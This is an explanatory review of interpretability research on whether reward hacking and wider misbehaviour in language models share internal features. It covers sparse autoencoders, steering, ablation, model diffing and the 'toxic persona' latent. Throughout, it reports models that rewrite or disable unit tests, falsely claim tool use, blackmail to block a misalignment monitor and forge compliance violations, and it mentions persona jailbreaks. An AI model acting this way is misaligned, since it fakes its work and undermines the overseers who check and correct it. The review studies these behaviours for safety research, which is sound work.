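# Internal features shared by reward hacking and wider misbehavior in language models trained to hack

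## The question and the concepts it needs

Developers train language models to write software by giving them programming problems and scoring the results automatically. The score usually comes from unit tests, short programs that check whether the code returns the right answers. A model can pass them by solving the problem, or by rewriting the tests so that anything passes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on unit tests. Although their training in cheating involved only programming tasks, the models also became more likely to give confident answers to questions that call for tools they did not have, in effect claiming a lookup or a calculation that never happened.

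Cheating on a test and bluffing about a tool seem to have little in common. They may appear together because both depend on the same thing inside the model, such as a representation of deceit that the training strengthened. Or the training may have changed several things at once, giving the two behaviors separate causes. Both explanations predict the same output, so researchers cannot tell which is right by reading it. They therefore examine the numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer, look for what changed during training, and alter it to see which behaviors change.

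### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines it with two quantities: r\*(x, y) is how good output y really is as a response to prompt x, and r̃(x, y) is the score it receives in training. Training can directly optimize only r̃. Reward hacking occurs when this optimization shifts the model toward outputs that score high on r̃ while r\* falls. For example, if a model rewrites a test suite so that its program passes, r̃ is at its maximum, but the program may not work at all. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

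That definition also covers padding an answer because graders favor length. Research on wider misbehavior mostly concerns cruder hacks, in which the model edits the tests, skips them, or writes the expected answers into its code. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, in which the score is correct but the model learns a slightly different goal that shows only in new situations. Reward hacking is visible during training, so researchers can count the hacks and identify which models learned to hack.

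A hacking-trained model is one that learned to hack through fine-tuning (further training on example answers) or reinforcement learning (training on scored attempts). A control model went through the same training but did not learn to hack. Wider misbehavior is deception, sabotage or harmful conduct outside the tasks on which the model learned to hack.

The question of a shared cause goes back to an experiment that did not involve reward hacking. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code that was not labeled as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then gave malicious answers to selected unrelated questions 20% of the time, and to a larger set 5.9% of the time. GPT-4o without this training almost never did. According to *Re-Emergent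 Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. Betley's team called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning wider misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior.

Writing insecure code is bad work, but it does not exploit a grader, so the result does not automatically carry over to reward hacking. Later experiments tested reward hacking separately, including an open replication with reinforcement learning in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026).

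### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers usually read activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open model that Nadaf examined in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), has 48 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each layer.

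A single number in the list rarely stands for anything a person could name. Researchers in this field work on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. The further the activations extend along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. For example, suppose a token's activations are h = (2, 6) and d = (0.6, 0.8) is a direction of length 1. To get the token's reading along d, we multiply entry by entry and add, so h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 6.

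One way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Meek and colleagues took transcripts of a Qwen model working on programming tasks, averaged the activations over the sentences where it was hacking, and subtracted the average over the rest of the same transcript. This method needs labeled examples, so someone must know beforehand what to look for. Researchers may not know that when they are asking what training changed.

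### Sparse autoencoders and latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a large stock of candidate directions without labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a big dictionary. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, give the standard form in two steps:

z = σ(h W_enc + b_enc)

SAE(h) = z W_dec + b_dec

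The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, and the function σ leaves most of its entries at zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its own direction, a row of W_dec, and adds up the results (the b terms are constant offsets). Training adjusts all the weights to make the sum match h as closely as possible. Because only a few entries may be active at a time, the network does best when each direction captures something that recurs across many texts, and many directions match recognizable concepts.

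An entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Each latent has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. The SAE that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained on GPT-4o has 2.1 million latents, of which 64 are active on any one token. In the toy example, a dictionary might contain (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) among many others. The SAE could then write h = (2, 6) as 6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6), with every other latent at zero. These two directions are at right angles, so the strength of the first equals the reading of 6 found above. In a real dictionary, the directions are not all at right angles, so a latent's strength can differ from the reading along its direction.

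Researchers name a latent by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. "Feature" is a broader term for any direction that represents a concept, whether it was found with an SAE, by subtracting averages, or by another method.

### Steering and ablation

To learn whether a feature affects behavior, researchers change it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations:

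h → h + αd

With α = 5, the activations (2, 6) become (2 + 3, 6 + 4) = (5, 10), and the reading along d rises from 6 to 11. With α = −5, they become (−1, 2) and the reading falls to 1. The effect of a given α depends on how large the activations are. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports an average activation length of about 1,577 at the steered layer in one small Qwen model and about 35 in a Llama model. An α of 10 is less than 1% of the average length in the Qwen model but more than a quarter of it in the Llama model. Too large an α makes the model incoherent, and OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) acknowledges that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument".

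Ablation takes the feature's information away, and there are two ways to do it. Projecting the direction out sets the reading to zero:

h → h − (h·d)d

In the example, this gives (2, 6) − 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2), whose component along d is 0. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes this component at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can otherwise add it back.

The other way fixes the reading at its average m over some body of text:

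h → h − (h·d)d + md

If m = 4, the result is (−1.6, 1.2) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 4.4), with a reading of 4. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) explains why this can be the fairer test. If the reading is close to 4 on all text, it carries no information about the text, but later layers may have come to rely on it as a constant. Setting it to zero then puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so performance drops and the feature wrongly appears important.

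The methods give different results on a second token with a reading of only 1. Steering with α = −5 takes that reading to −4, projection takes it to 0, and averaging raises it to 4. Averaging removes the variation in a feature but keeps its usual level. If training raised the feature everywhere, an average taken from the hacking-trained model preserves the increase under investigation, whereas an average from the control model would undo it.

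### Four possible answers

Suppose that a feature is more active in a hacking-trained model than in its control. At least four accounts fit.

- The feature drives both the hacking and the wider misbehavior.
- One feature drives the hacking and a separate one drives the wider misbehavior, and training raised both.
- Learning to hack raised the feature, but it drives only the wider misbehavior.
- The feature registers what the model is writing and drives neither. A model that hacks writes more about tests and workarounds, and the feature responds to such text.

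The increase in activity is common to all four, so it does not distinguish between them. Researchers can tell them apart by intervening, if they measure both hacking and wider misbehavior each time.

| Account | Steering the feature up in the original model | Ablating the feature in the hacking-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One feature drives both | More hacking, more wider misbehavior | Less of both |
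| Separate features | Each feature raises only its own behavior | Each removal lowers only its own behavior |
| Drives only the wider misbehavior | More wider misbehavior, hacking unchanged | Less wider misbehavior, hacking unchanged |
| Registers the text | No more effect than a random direction | No more effect than a random direction |

Real results will be less clear-cut than the table. Steering along a direction halfway between two separate features changes both behaviors, so the direction looks like a single shared cause. Researchers can check for this by looking for more specific directions and testing whether each one changes only one of the behaviors.

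An intervention that suppresses two behaviors can also mislead us about whether they share a cause. Nadaf projected a small set of directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equally large random set changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. A shared cause would explain both results, but so would an intervention that prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior, leaving nothing to generalize. Ablating the feature after training, in a model that already shows both behaviors, avoids this problem. Nadaf's models were also trained on bad advice, not reward hacking.

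It is hard to tell whether hacking and the wider misbehavior have separate features or whether there is only a feature that drives the wider misbehavior, because a test on the misbehavior feature gives the same result in both cases. The two cases differ in whether another feature drives the hacking, but failing to find one proves little, since the skill of hacking may be spread over many small changes in the weights. It is also unclear why training would raise a feature that does nothing for the score. Nadaf describes one possible mechanism, the accumulation account, in which the changes that serve the narrow task happen to fall partly on directions that govern unrelated behavior.

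The possibility that a feature only registers text should be taken seriously. Meek and colleagues built one direction from sentences in which the model hacks and another from sentences in which it declines to, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model stops reasoning and acts, so a feature chosen because it fires on hacks may partly track the approach of a decision, honest or not. Running the hacking-trained model and the control on identical text is a useful check, though it doesn't replace the steering test. If the gap in the feature's activity closes, the feature was responding to the words, and if the gap stays, training changed how the model processes them.

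A feature's name can't replace that test either. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent that had been labeled "AI self-disclaimer" based on the passages that activated it most strongly. When they added enough of it, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 87.5% to zero. Similarly, a latent labeled "deception" does not necessarily make a model deceive.

An ablation that has no effect also does not show that a feature is unused. The same researchers found three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and tire-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three turned them into placeholder text.

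Finally, wider misbehavior includes several kinds of behavior that can vary separately. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that steering one latent produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while steering a different latent did produce errors. A feature might therefore be involved in both rewriting tests and bluffing about tools but not in sabotage, so each kind of misbehavior needs to be measured separately.

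## Choosing the hacking-trained model, its controls and the tests of wider misbehavior

Steering and ablation can distinguish between these accounts only if the model both hacks and misbehaves elsewhere, and the control model differs from it in little besides the hacking. Both conditions are hard to meet. Every common way of producing a hacking-trained model also changes other things, so a feature found in the comparison may come from those changes. The last route in the table uses synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on invented documents that state certain facts. In this case, the documents describe possible hacks.

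| Route to a hacking-trained model | What changes besides the hacking | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written hacks | Tone, length and subject of the examples | Fine-tuning on honest answers to similar prompts |
| Reinforcement learning with an exploitable grader | Skill at the task, and whatever any reinforcement learning changes | The same training with the flaw repaired |
| The same, with the exploit described in the prompt | Exposure to text about cheating, and obedience to what the prompt says about it | The same prompt and training with the flaw repaired |
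| Synthetic documents, then reinforcement learning | Ideas about hacking, and about AI systems that hack | The documents alone, and the documents followed by training with the flaw repaired |

### Written hacks

School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Mia Taylor and colleagues released in 2025, supplies written hacks for fine-tuning. Its examples are simple conversations in which an assistant exploits how its answer is scored. If a summary earns points for every keyword it contains, the answer might be little more than a string of keywords. Yudelson and Ivanov say in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that many of the tasks have nothing to do with computers. They summarize Taylor's results as showing that the fine-tuned models went on to hack in unfamiliar tasks, and that some, but not all, became misaligned in other ways.

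A model that learns from written examples picks up their style along with the hacking, so the control examples should share that style. The dataset includes a control set of honest examples that are otherwise very similar to the hacks. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the experiment with both sets and found that only the hacks caused emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on answers that profess unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, and it also became misaligned, though nothing in the answers is harmful. Popular tastes had no such effect. If unusual answers alone can cause misalignment, then comparing the hacks with ordinary answers is not enough, because any effect could come from the hacks being unusual rather than from the hacking itself.

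Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, used a less closely matched control. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on School of Reward Hacks and the control copy on Stanford Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both copies, and a classifier to tell the copies apart. When they applied the classifier to models trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking data, its estimate of hacking generally rose with the share of hacking data. We would expect this rise whether the classifier detects hacking or the style of School of Reward Hacks, since both increase together. But its classifications of the mixtures agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers (F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it probably tracks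 hacking to some extent. Retraining it with a control copy fine-tuned on the dataset's own control set would show how much of the signal came from style.

### Hacks learned through reinforcement

In reinforcement learning the model produces the hacks itself, which is closer to how the problem arises in practice, but many models never find the loophole. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the puzzle file and the checker file, so it can pass the checker with wrong arithmetic, and any attempt that does so counts as a hack. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to hack.

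The result changed when Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions cheated, and the filter had not removed them because it kept any solution that passed. Several models that had not learned to hack before now did, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its attempts. It nearly always overrode the checker, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number. These models differ in size as well as training, but the contrast suggests that a few early examples can determine which hack a model adopts. A control for such a model should be fine-tuned on the same data with honest solutions in place of the cheating ones, then trained by reinforcement learning with a repaired checker.

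Even in that comparison, the two models would probably differ in skill as well as honesty. The models got worse at solving the puzzle honestly as they learned to hack, while a control trained with a sound checker would probably improve. A feature for careful arithmetic could therefore be mistaken for one connected with cheating. A second pair of models trained on other tasks, like the pair in OpenAI's GPT-4o study, makes such mistakes easier to spot.

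If the prompt describes the exploit, the model doesn't have to find it, but it also reads about cheating throughout training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute described three hacks to their models and told the models not to use them. A model that learned to hack therefore also learned to ignore instructions, and a feature for disobedience could become more active along with one for cheating. They trained the control on the same prompt with the hacks disabled, so both models saw the same text. The models still differed in disobedience, because only the one that hacked broke the instruction.

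### What documents do on their own

In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Arun Jose and Julian Stastny of Redwood Research compared the prompted and document-trained routes in one environment. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect test cases, so a correct program fails. A model can still score by ending the program before any test runs, or by recognizing the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for 24 steps with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones.

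In the prompted setting, with five training runs per condition, the system prompt described both hacks. In the document setting, with four runs per condition, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 56,000 invented documents mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and applied the same reinforcement learning afterward. The documents presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. In both settings, the models that learned to hack ended with a hack rate of about 100%.

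The misalignment score is an average of ten numbers. Eight come from Petri, an automated auditor that stages conversations meant to draw out bad conduct, with a judge model that rates the transcripts for deception, cooperation with misuse and similar faults. The other two are rates of misbehavior over 100 attempts at a staged scenario:

- **Monitor Disruption:** the model learns that a company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment from its internals, and has information it could use for blackmail to stop this.
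- **Frame Colleague:** a firm's board will expand its AI trading program after one more compliance violation by a human manager, and the model is in a position to invent one.

A score of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of answers were misaligned. Runs of the prompted hackers scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and runs of the document-trained hackers between 0.37 and 0.55. Nine runs can be split into groups of five and four in 126 ways, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four. This gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with this design.

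Part of that difference comes from the documents rather than from hacking. Before any reinforcement learning, the documents alone had raised the Monitor Disruption rate from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to a ten-part average. Jose and Stastny are not sure why, and they note that critics have called this kind of scenario unrealistic. Diluting the documents to 1% of the mixture did not reduce the effect. Without Monitor Disruption, the average scores were as follows.

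| Stage of training | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| After reinforcement learning with the hacks patched | not given | 0.334 |
| After reinforcement learning that taught hacking | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The document-trained hackers scored 0.167 above the original Llama. The documents account for 0.033 of this increase, reinforcement learning without hacking for 0.036, and hacking for the remaining 0.098. This split is rough because each condition had four runs. Still, anyone who compared only the final model and the original would attribute the whole increase to hacking, and a comparison of their features would have the same problem. In the prompted setting, hacking raised the score by only 0.033, so there is a much smaller effect to explain.

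A patched environment can also fail as a control. GRPO changes a model only when attempts at the same problem earn different scores. If the problems are still impossible once the hacks are gone, every attempt fails and the control model stays close to the model it started from. The patched environment therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve without hacking.

Training on documents can also create the link that researchers hope to discover. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents in which AI systems that hack also prefer consequentialist answers to moral questions, meaning answers that judge an act by its outcome. Learning to hack made Llama noticeably more consequentialist only if it had first been trained on these documents. A feature shared by hacking and deception in a document-trained model could likewise come from the documents, especially if they describe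 hacking models as deceitful.

One way to control for vocabulary is to train a second model on documents that use the same terms but make the opposite claims. Hu, Wright and colleagues did this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They invented one set of documents in which Anthropic's model Claude often hacks and another in which it never does. Neither set contains demonstrations of hacking. The reward hacking rate of Haiku, a small Claude model, was 4.1% before this training, 7.2% after training on the documents that said Claude hacks, and 2.9% after training on the others. After brief reinforcement learning on answer format, the documents that said Claude hacks also increased deception, while the others had no effect on it. Since both models had read extensively about reward hacking, the vocabulary can't explain the difference.

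Hu and colleagues also found that standard post-training removed most of the harmful effects. After another kind of fine-tuning, their models showed very little reward-seeking, but when reinforcement learning then encouraged hacking, the models trained on documents saying that Claude hacks sought reward considerably more than the others. A clean behavioral score before reinforcement learning therefore does not guarantee that the documents left the model's internals unchanged.

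### Reliable hacking with little wider misbehavior

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning on the company's own coding environments produced both hacking and strong, consistent wider misbehavior, including sabotage. Because outsiders have no access to those environments or to Claude's weights, Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce the result with two sizes each of two open models, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks. With documents instead of prompt hints, only the Olmo models learned to hack.

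The wider misbehavior was inconsistent. The prompted runs below are among the most misaligned found, while the document-trained runs shown are all the ones that learned to hack. The general questions, like those Betley's team used, involve no task or grader.

| Training run | General questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompted | 2.1% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompted | 1.2% | 7% | 27% |
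| GPT-OSS 20B, prompted | 1.3% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 15% |

Even the run with 65% is doubtful, because its control, trained the same way but with the hacks disabled, also drifted toward misalignment. The gap in their overall scores was therefore not clearly significant. The documents alone raised the overall scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B. Jose and Stastny found a similar rise in Llama, but MacDiarmid's team found none.

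Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of exploitable coding environments, without using documents or hints. Both models found hacks for themselves, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. In an environment designed to have no universal exploit, GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. Both models also hacked more in environments they had not trained on. But their scores on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study stayed at about zero, except that Kimi occasionally failed Monitor Disruption, which it had also failed before training.

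Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke wider misalignment by adding prompts that condemned hacking as evil or as the mark of a broken model. GPT-OSS soon went back to hacking, but the tests still showed no misalignment, so hacking against instructions was not enough to cause it, at least in this model. Fine-tuning in the style of Betley's experiment does misalign both models. Their best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a set of tricks without a general disposition to match. They also consider that synthetic documents might tie hacking to a malicious character in advance, but the prompted runs at the UK institute and at Anthropic produced some misbehavior without such documents. The training may also have been too short or poorly tuned.

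A reader commented under their post that several unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way had all failed. This is hearsay, but if true, it would mean that the published record overstates how often hacking leads to wider misbehavior.

### What a model that only hacks can show

Yudelson and Ivanov's GPT-OSS learned to hack but did not commit sabotage, which limits what it can show about how the two are linked. Suppose a deception feature is more active in this model than in its control. Ablating the feature might reduce the hacking, but there is no sabotage to reduce. Steering the feature up in the original model might produce sabotage. That would show that the feature can cause sabotage, but not that learning to hack causes sabotage through that feature.

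A model that rarely misbehaves is nearly as unsuitable as one that never does, because the effect of ablating a feature is hard to detect. Suppose an ablation halves the rate of misbehavior. If the rate falls from 65% to 32.5%, a researcher needs about 35 answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. If it falls from 2% to 1%, the researcher needs about 2,300. With only 100 answers from a weakly misaligned model, a researcher will usually detect no effect, even from features that matter.

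Models that hack but otherwise behave well are still useful as a second control. Inoculation prompting deliberately produces such models by adding an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behavior. Jose and Stastny told Llama in the prompt that hacking was acceptable or helpful, and it learned to hack but scored about the same on tests of wider misbehavior as models that had never learned to. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before their fine-tuning examples and got a similar result. A feature that contributes only to hacking should be more active than normal in both inoculated and ordinary hacking models, while one that drives wider misbehavior should be more active in the ordinary ones than in the inoculated ones.

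Inoculation isn't dependable. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it in Olmo 7B, where some of the highest rates came from inoculated runs. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out misalignment in inoculated models. A feature might therefore be raised in an inoculated model but have no effect until a particular prompt triggers it, so researchers should confirm that the model behaves well under several prompts before using it as a contrast.

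### How far the test should be from the training

A model that disables the tests and submits its program as finished is falsely claiming success. If researchers also use false claims of success to measure wider misbehavior, they will almost inevitably find a shared feature, because the two behaviors are largely the same act. That feature would be weak evidence that hacking and sabotage have a common cause.

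Tests with new hacks are even closer to the trained behavior. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* examines whether training on low-stakes hacks carries over to high-stakes ones. The behavior is still hacking, so a positive result shows how far the hacking has spread. These tests are still necessary, because interpreting an ablation requires knowing how much the model hacks. The prompt has to be neutral, since the features are supposed to explain the model's inclination to hack, and a prompt that asks for exploits measures its ability. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on 13 types of exploit that were absent from their fine-tuning. When the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. When it did not, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen fewer than 5%.

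Bluffing about a missing tool, as the cheating models in OpenAI's study did, is somewhat less like hacking a test suite because there are no tests to defeat, but the model still reports work it never did. Political flattery, which Hu and colleagues measured, involves pleasing the person who asks, without any false report of work. Betley's general questions are less like hacking still because they involve neither a task nor a score, and even the worst runs in the UK study stayed below 5% on them. Yudelson and Ivanov saw essentially no undesired behavior in any test where the model could not at least guess at a reward.

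The Frame Colleague evaluation accounted for most of the increase in misbehavior in the UK institute's document-trained models, and it may be closer to reward hacking than its subject suggests. The board has set a condition for expanding the AI program, and the model meets it by forging evidence of a violation. This resembles the trained behavior, with the board in place of a grader and the violation in place of a passing test. A feature that drives both might represent something like "fake whatever the check looks for", which would be a shared cause, but narrower than malice or a general readiness to deceive. Testing the feature's effect on a harmful act that satisfies no stated condition would help distinguish these possibilities.

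A study should use several tests of misbehavior that vary in how closely they resemble reward hacking, and should choose them before examining any features. Otherwise, researchers could easily keep only the test on which their favored feature happens to work. At least one test that is quite unlike reward hacking should show a clear difference between the hacking-trained model and its control. If none does, the model is unsuitable for studying features shared by hacking and wider misbehavior, however reliably it hacks.

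Some zeros and some high scores come from the test itself rather than the model's tendency to misbehave. One scenario in the Anthropic set requires the model to decode a simple cipher before it can misbehave, and most open models scored zero because they couldn't read the message. The original judges inflated other scores by marking gibberish, confusion and philosophical discussion of self-preservation as misaligned, until Golechha and colleagues replaced them with a stricter judge. This is especially important when testing interventions, because strong steering makes a model incoherent, and judges like the original ones would record that incoherence as misconduct.

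A model may also behave better because the prompt marks the situation as a test. When Golechha and colleagues told a hacking Olmo 32B that it was under evaluation, its misalignment fell by more than when they told it to act ethically, though the differences were small and they tried only two models. Ablating a feature could likewise reduce misalignment by changing whether the model treats the scenario as a test, even if the feature plays no part in deception.

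## Finding candidate features by comparing models before and after training

A large sparse autoencoder has far too many latents for researchers to steer each one, so they need a way to choose which to test. Model diffing shortens the list by comparing the internals of two related models, usually one model before and after training, to find what changed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI released a version of this method in 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their main models, and those in the later studies that used similar methods, were trained on bad advice or insecure code, not on reward hacks. The OpenAI team also tried the method on a GPT-4o trained to cheat on unit tests, but only as a preliminary study.

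### From 2.1 million latents to ten

To produce misaligned models, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each question came with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on the wrong answers from any one field made GPT-4o misaligned well outside that field. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

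The researchers measured misalignment with 44 prompts from Betley's team, on subjects such as hangovers, scuba diving without training, and what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grader model rated the malice of each answer from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. If an answer was garbled, off-topic, absurd or a refusal, they sampled another so that confusion would not inflate the score.

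The search for features then went as follows.

1. Run the 44 prompts through the original model and the fine-tuned one, pass the middle-layer activations through the SAE, and average each latent's strength over all tokens outside the system message.
2. Subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's, and rank the latents by how much they rose. The published ranking averages the rise over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.
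3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, at 0.4 times the typical length of the activations.
4. Take the 40 latents that cause the most misalignment, try each at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and choose the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
5. Keep the ten latents that cause the most misalignment under that limit, and subtract each one from the misaligned models to see whether they improve.
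6. Read the texts that activate the ten most strongly, to learn what they represent.

The subtraction in step 2 works only because Wang and colleagues used the same SAE for every model. They trained it once, on 136 billion tokens of ordinary text run through the GPT-4o base model, the version before any chat training. Each latent is therefore the same direction in every model they compared.

Strong steering makes the model incoherent, and the limit in step 4 keeps that incoherence from being counted as misalignment. Ranking, choosing and scoring the latents all used the same 44 prompts, which probably makes the ten chosen latents look somewhat stronger than they are. But those latents also changed behavior on a broader set of 179 prompts, so the effect is not limited to the original 44.

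### The toxic persona and sarcasm latents

All ten latents made the original GPT-4o more misaligned when added, and made the misaligned models less misaligned when subtracted.

| Latent | Name | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satirical bad advice that urges reckless schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Sarcastic tone in reported speech |
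| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic inversions of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down serious events |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
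| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue |

Latents are numbered in order of how much they rose, largest first, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise. It had the strongest effect on misalignment, and none of the nine latents that rose more are on the list.

Latent #10 activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text. In chat data it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training, and most strongly on those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen persona jailbreak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 96% of the time. The AUROC for separating them from other kinds of jailbreak is 0.93. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with the latent, the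 model answered like a comically evil villain. They concluded that the latent represents a type of character rather than a single trait, and named it the toxic persona latent.

Several of the other latents concern sarcasm. Their directions are more alike than those of random latents, but they are not duplicates. The training data were full of answers that read much like satire, such as a confident recommendation to ignore chest pain, which may explain why sarcasm plays a part in misalignment. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had higher activity in the latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice tended to raise activity in the understatement latent instead. No single latent produced the same pattern of misbehavior as any of the trained models, which suggests that several latents act together.

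Wang and colleagues also tested why training would raise the toxic persona latent. Fine-tuning lowers the loss, which is high when the model gives the training answers a low probability. They steered GPT-4o with the latent, without any fine-tuning, and measured its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Becoming more like a toxic character therefore directly lowers the loss when a model is trained to give bad advice. Under Nadaf's accumulation account, by contrast, such a feature would rise only by accident. This experiment does not settle whether the toxic persona also makes edits to a test file more likely.

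The toxic persona latent also rose at lower shares of bad data than misalignment did. In one experiment, the researchers kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied how many were bad. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. In both cases, the latent had already risen substantially at 5%, where the misalignment score was still zero. It is therefore a more sensitive sign of bad training data than the score from the 44 prompts.

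The same result shows that a raised latent can coexist with normal behavior. So does an experiment in the other direction, in which Wang and colleagues took the model misaligned by insecure code and trained it further on good health advice. After 35 steps, its misalignment was down to 0.5%, and the toxic persona latent had fallen but was still above its original level. A raised latent in a hacking-trained model therefore doesn't by itself show that the model will misbehave.

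### Latents that fell

A ranking by increase leaves out latents that training weakened. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), Tom Dupré la Tour took the 1,000 latents that had weakened most and added each one back to the misaligned models, again at 0.4 times the typical activation length.

The latent that had fallen furthest, which he numbered #-1, gave the best result. Adding it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. The other latents that restored good behavior all increased incoherence. Many of them relate to answering questions or giving advice, though one activates on tragic news.

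Latent #-1 activates on instructional web text that resembles ChatGPT's writing. In conversations, it activates most strongly on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is the most active latent. Subtracting it made GPT-4o's answers whimsical and abstract, while adding it made them plain and practical. Dupré la Tour called it the "assistant persona" latent. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues describe a similar direction in several other models, which they found without relying on models trained on bad advice. Steering away from this direction made the models more likely to identify as something other than an assistant, and movement along it predicted when they would slip into harmful or bizarre behavior.

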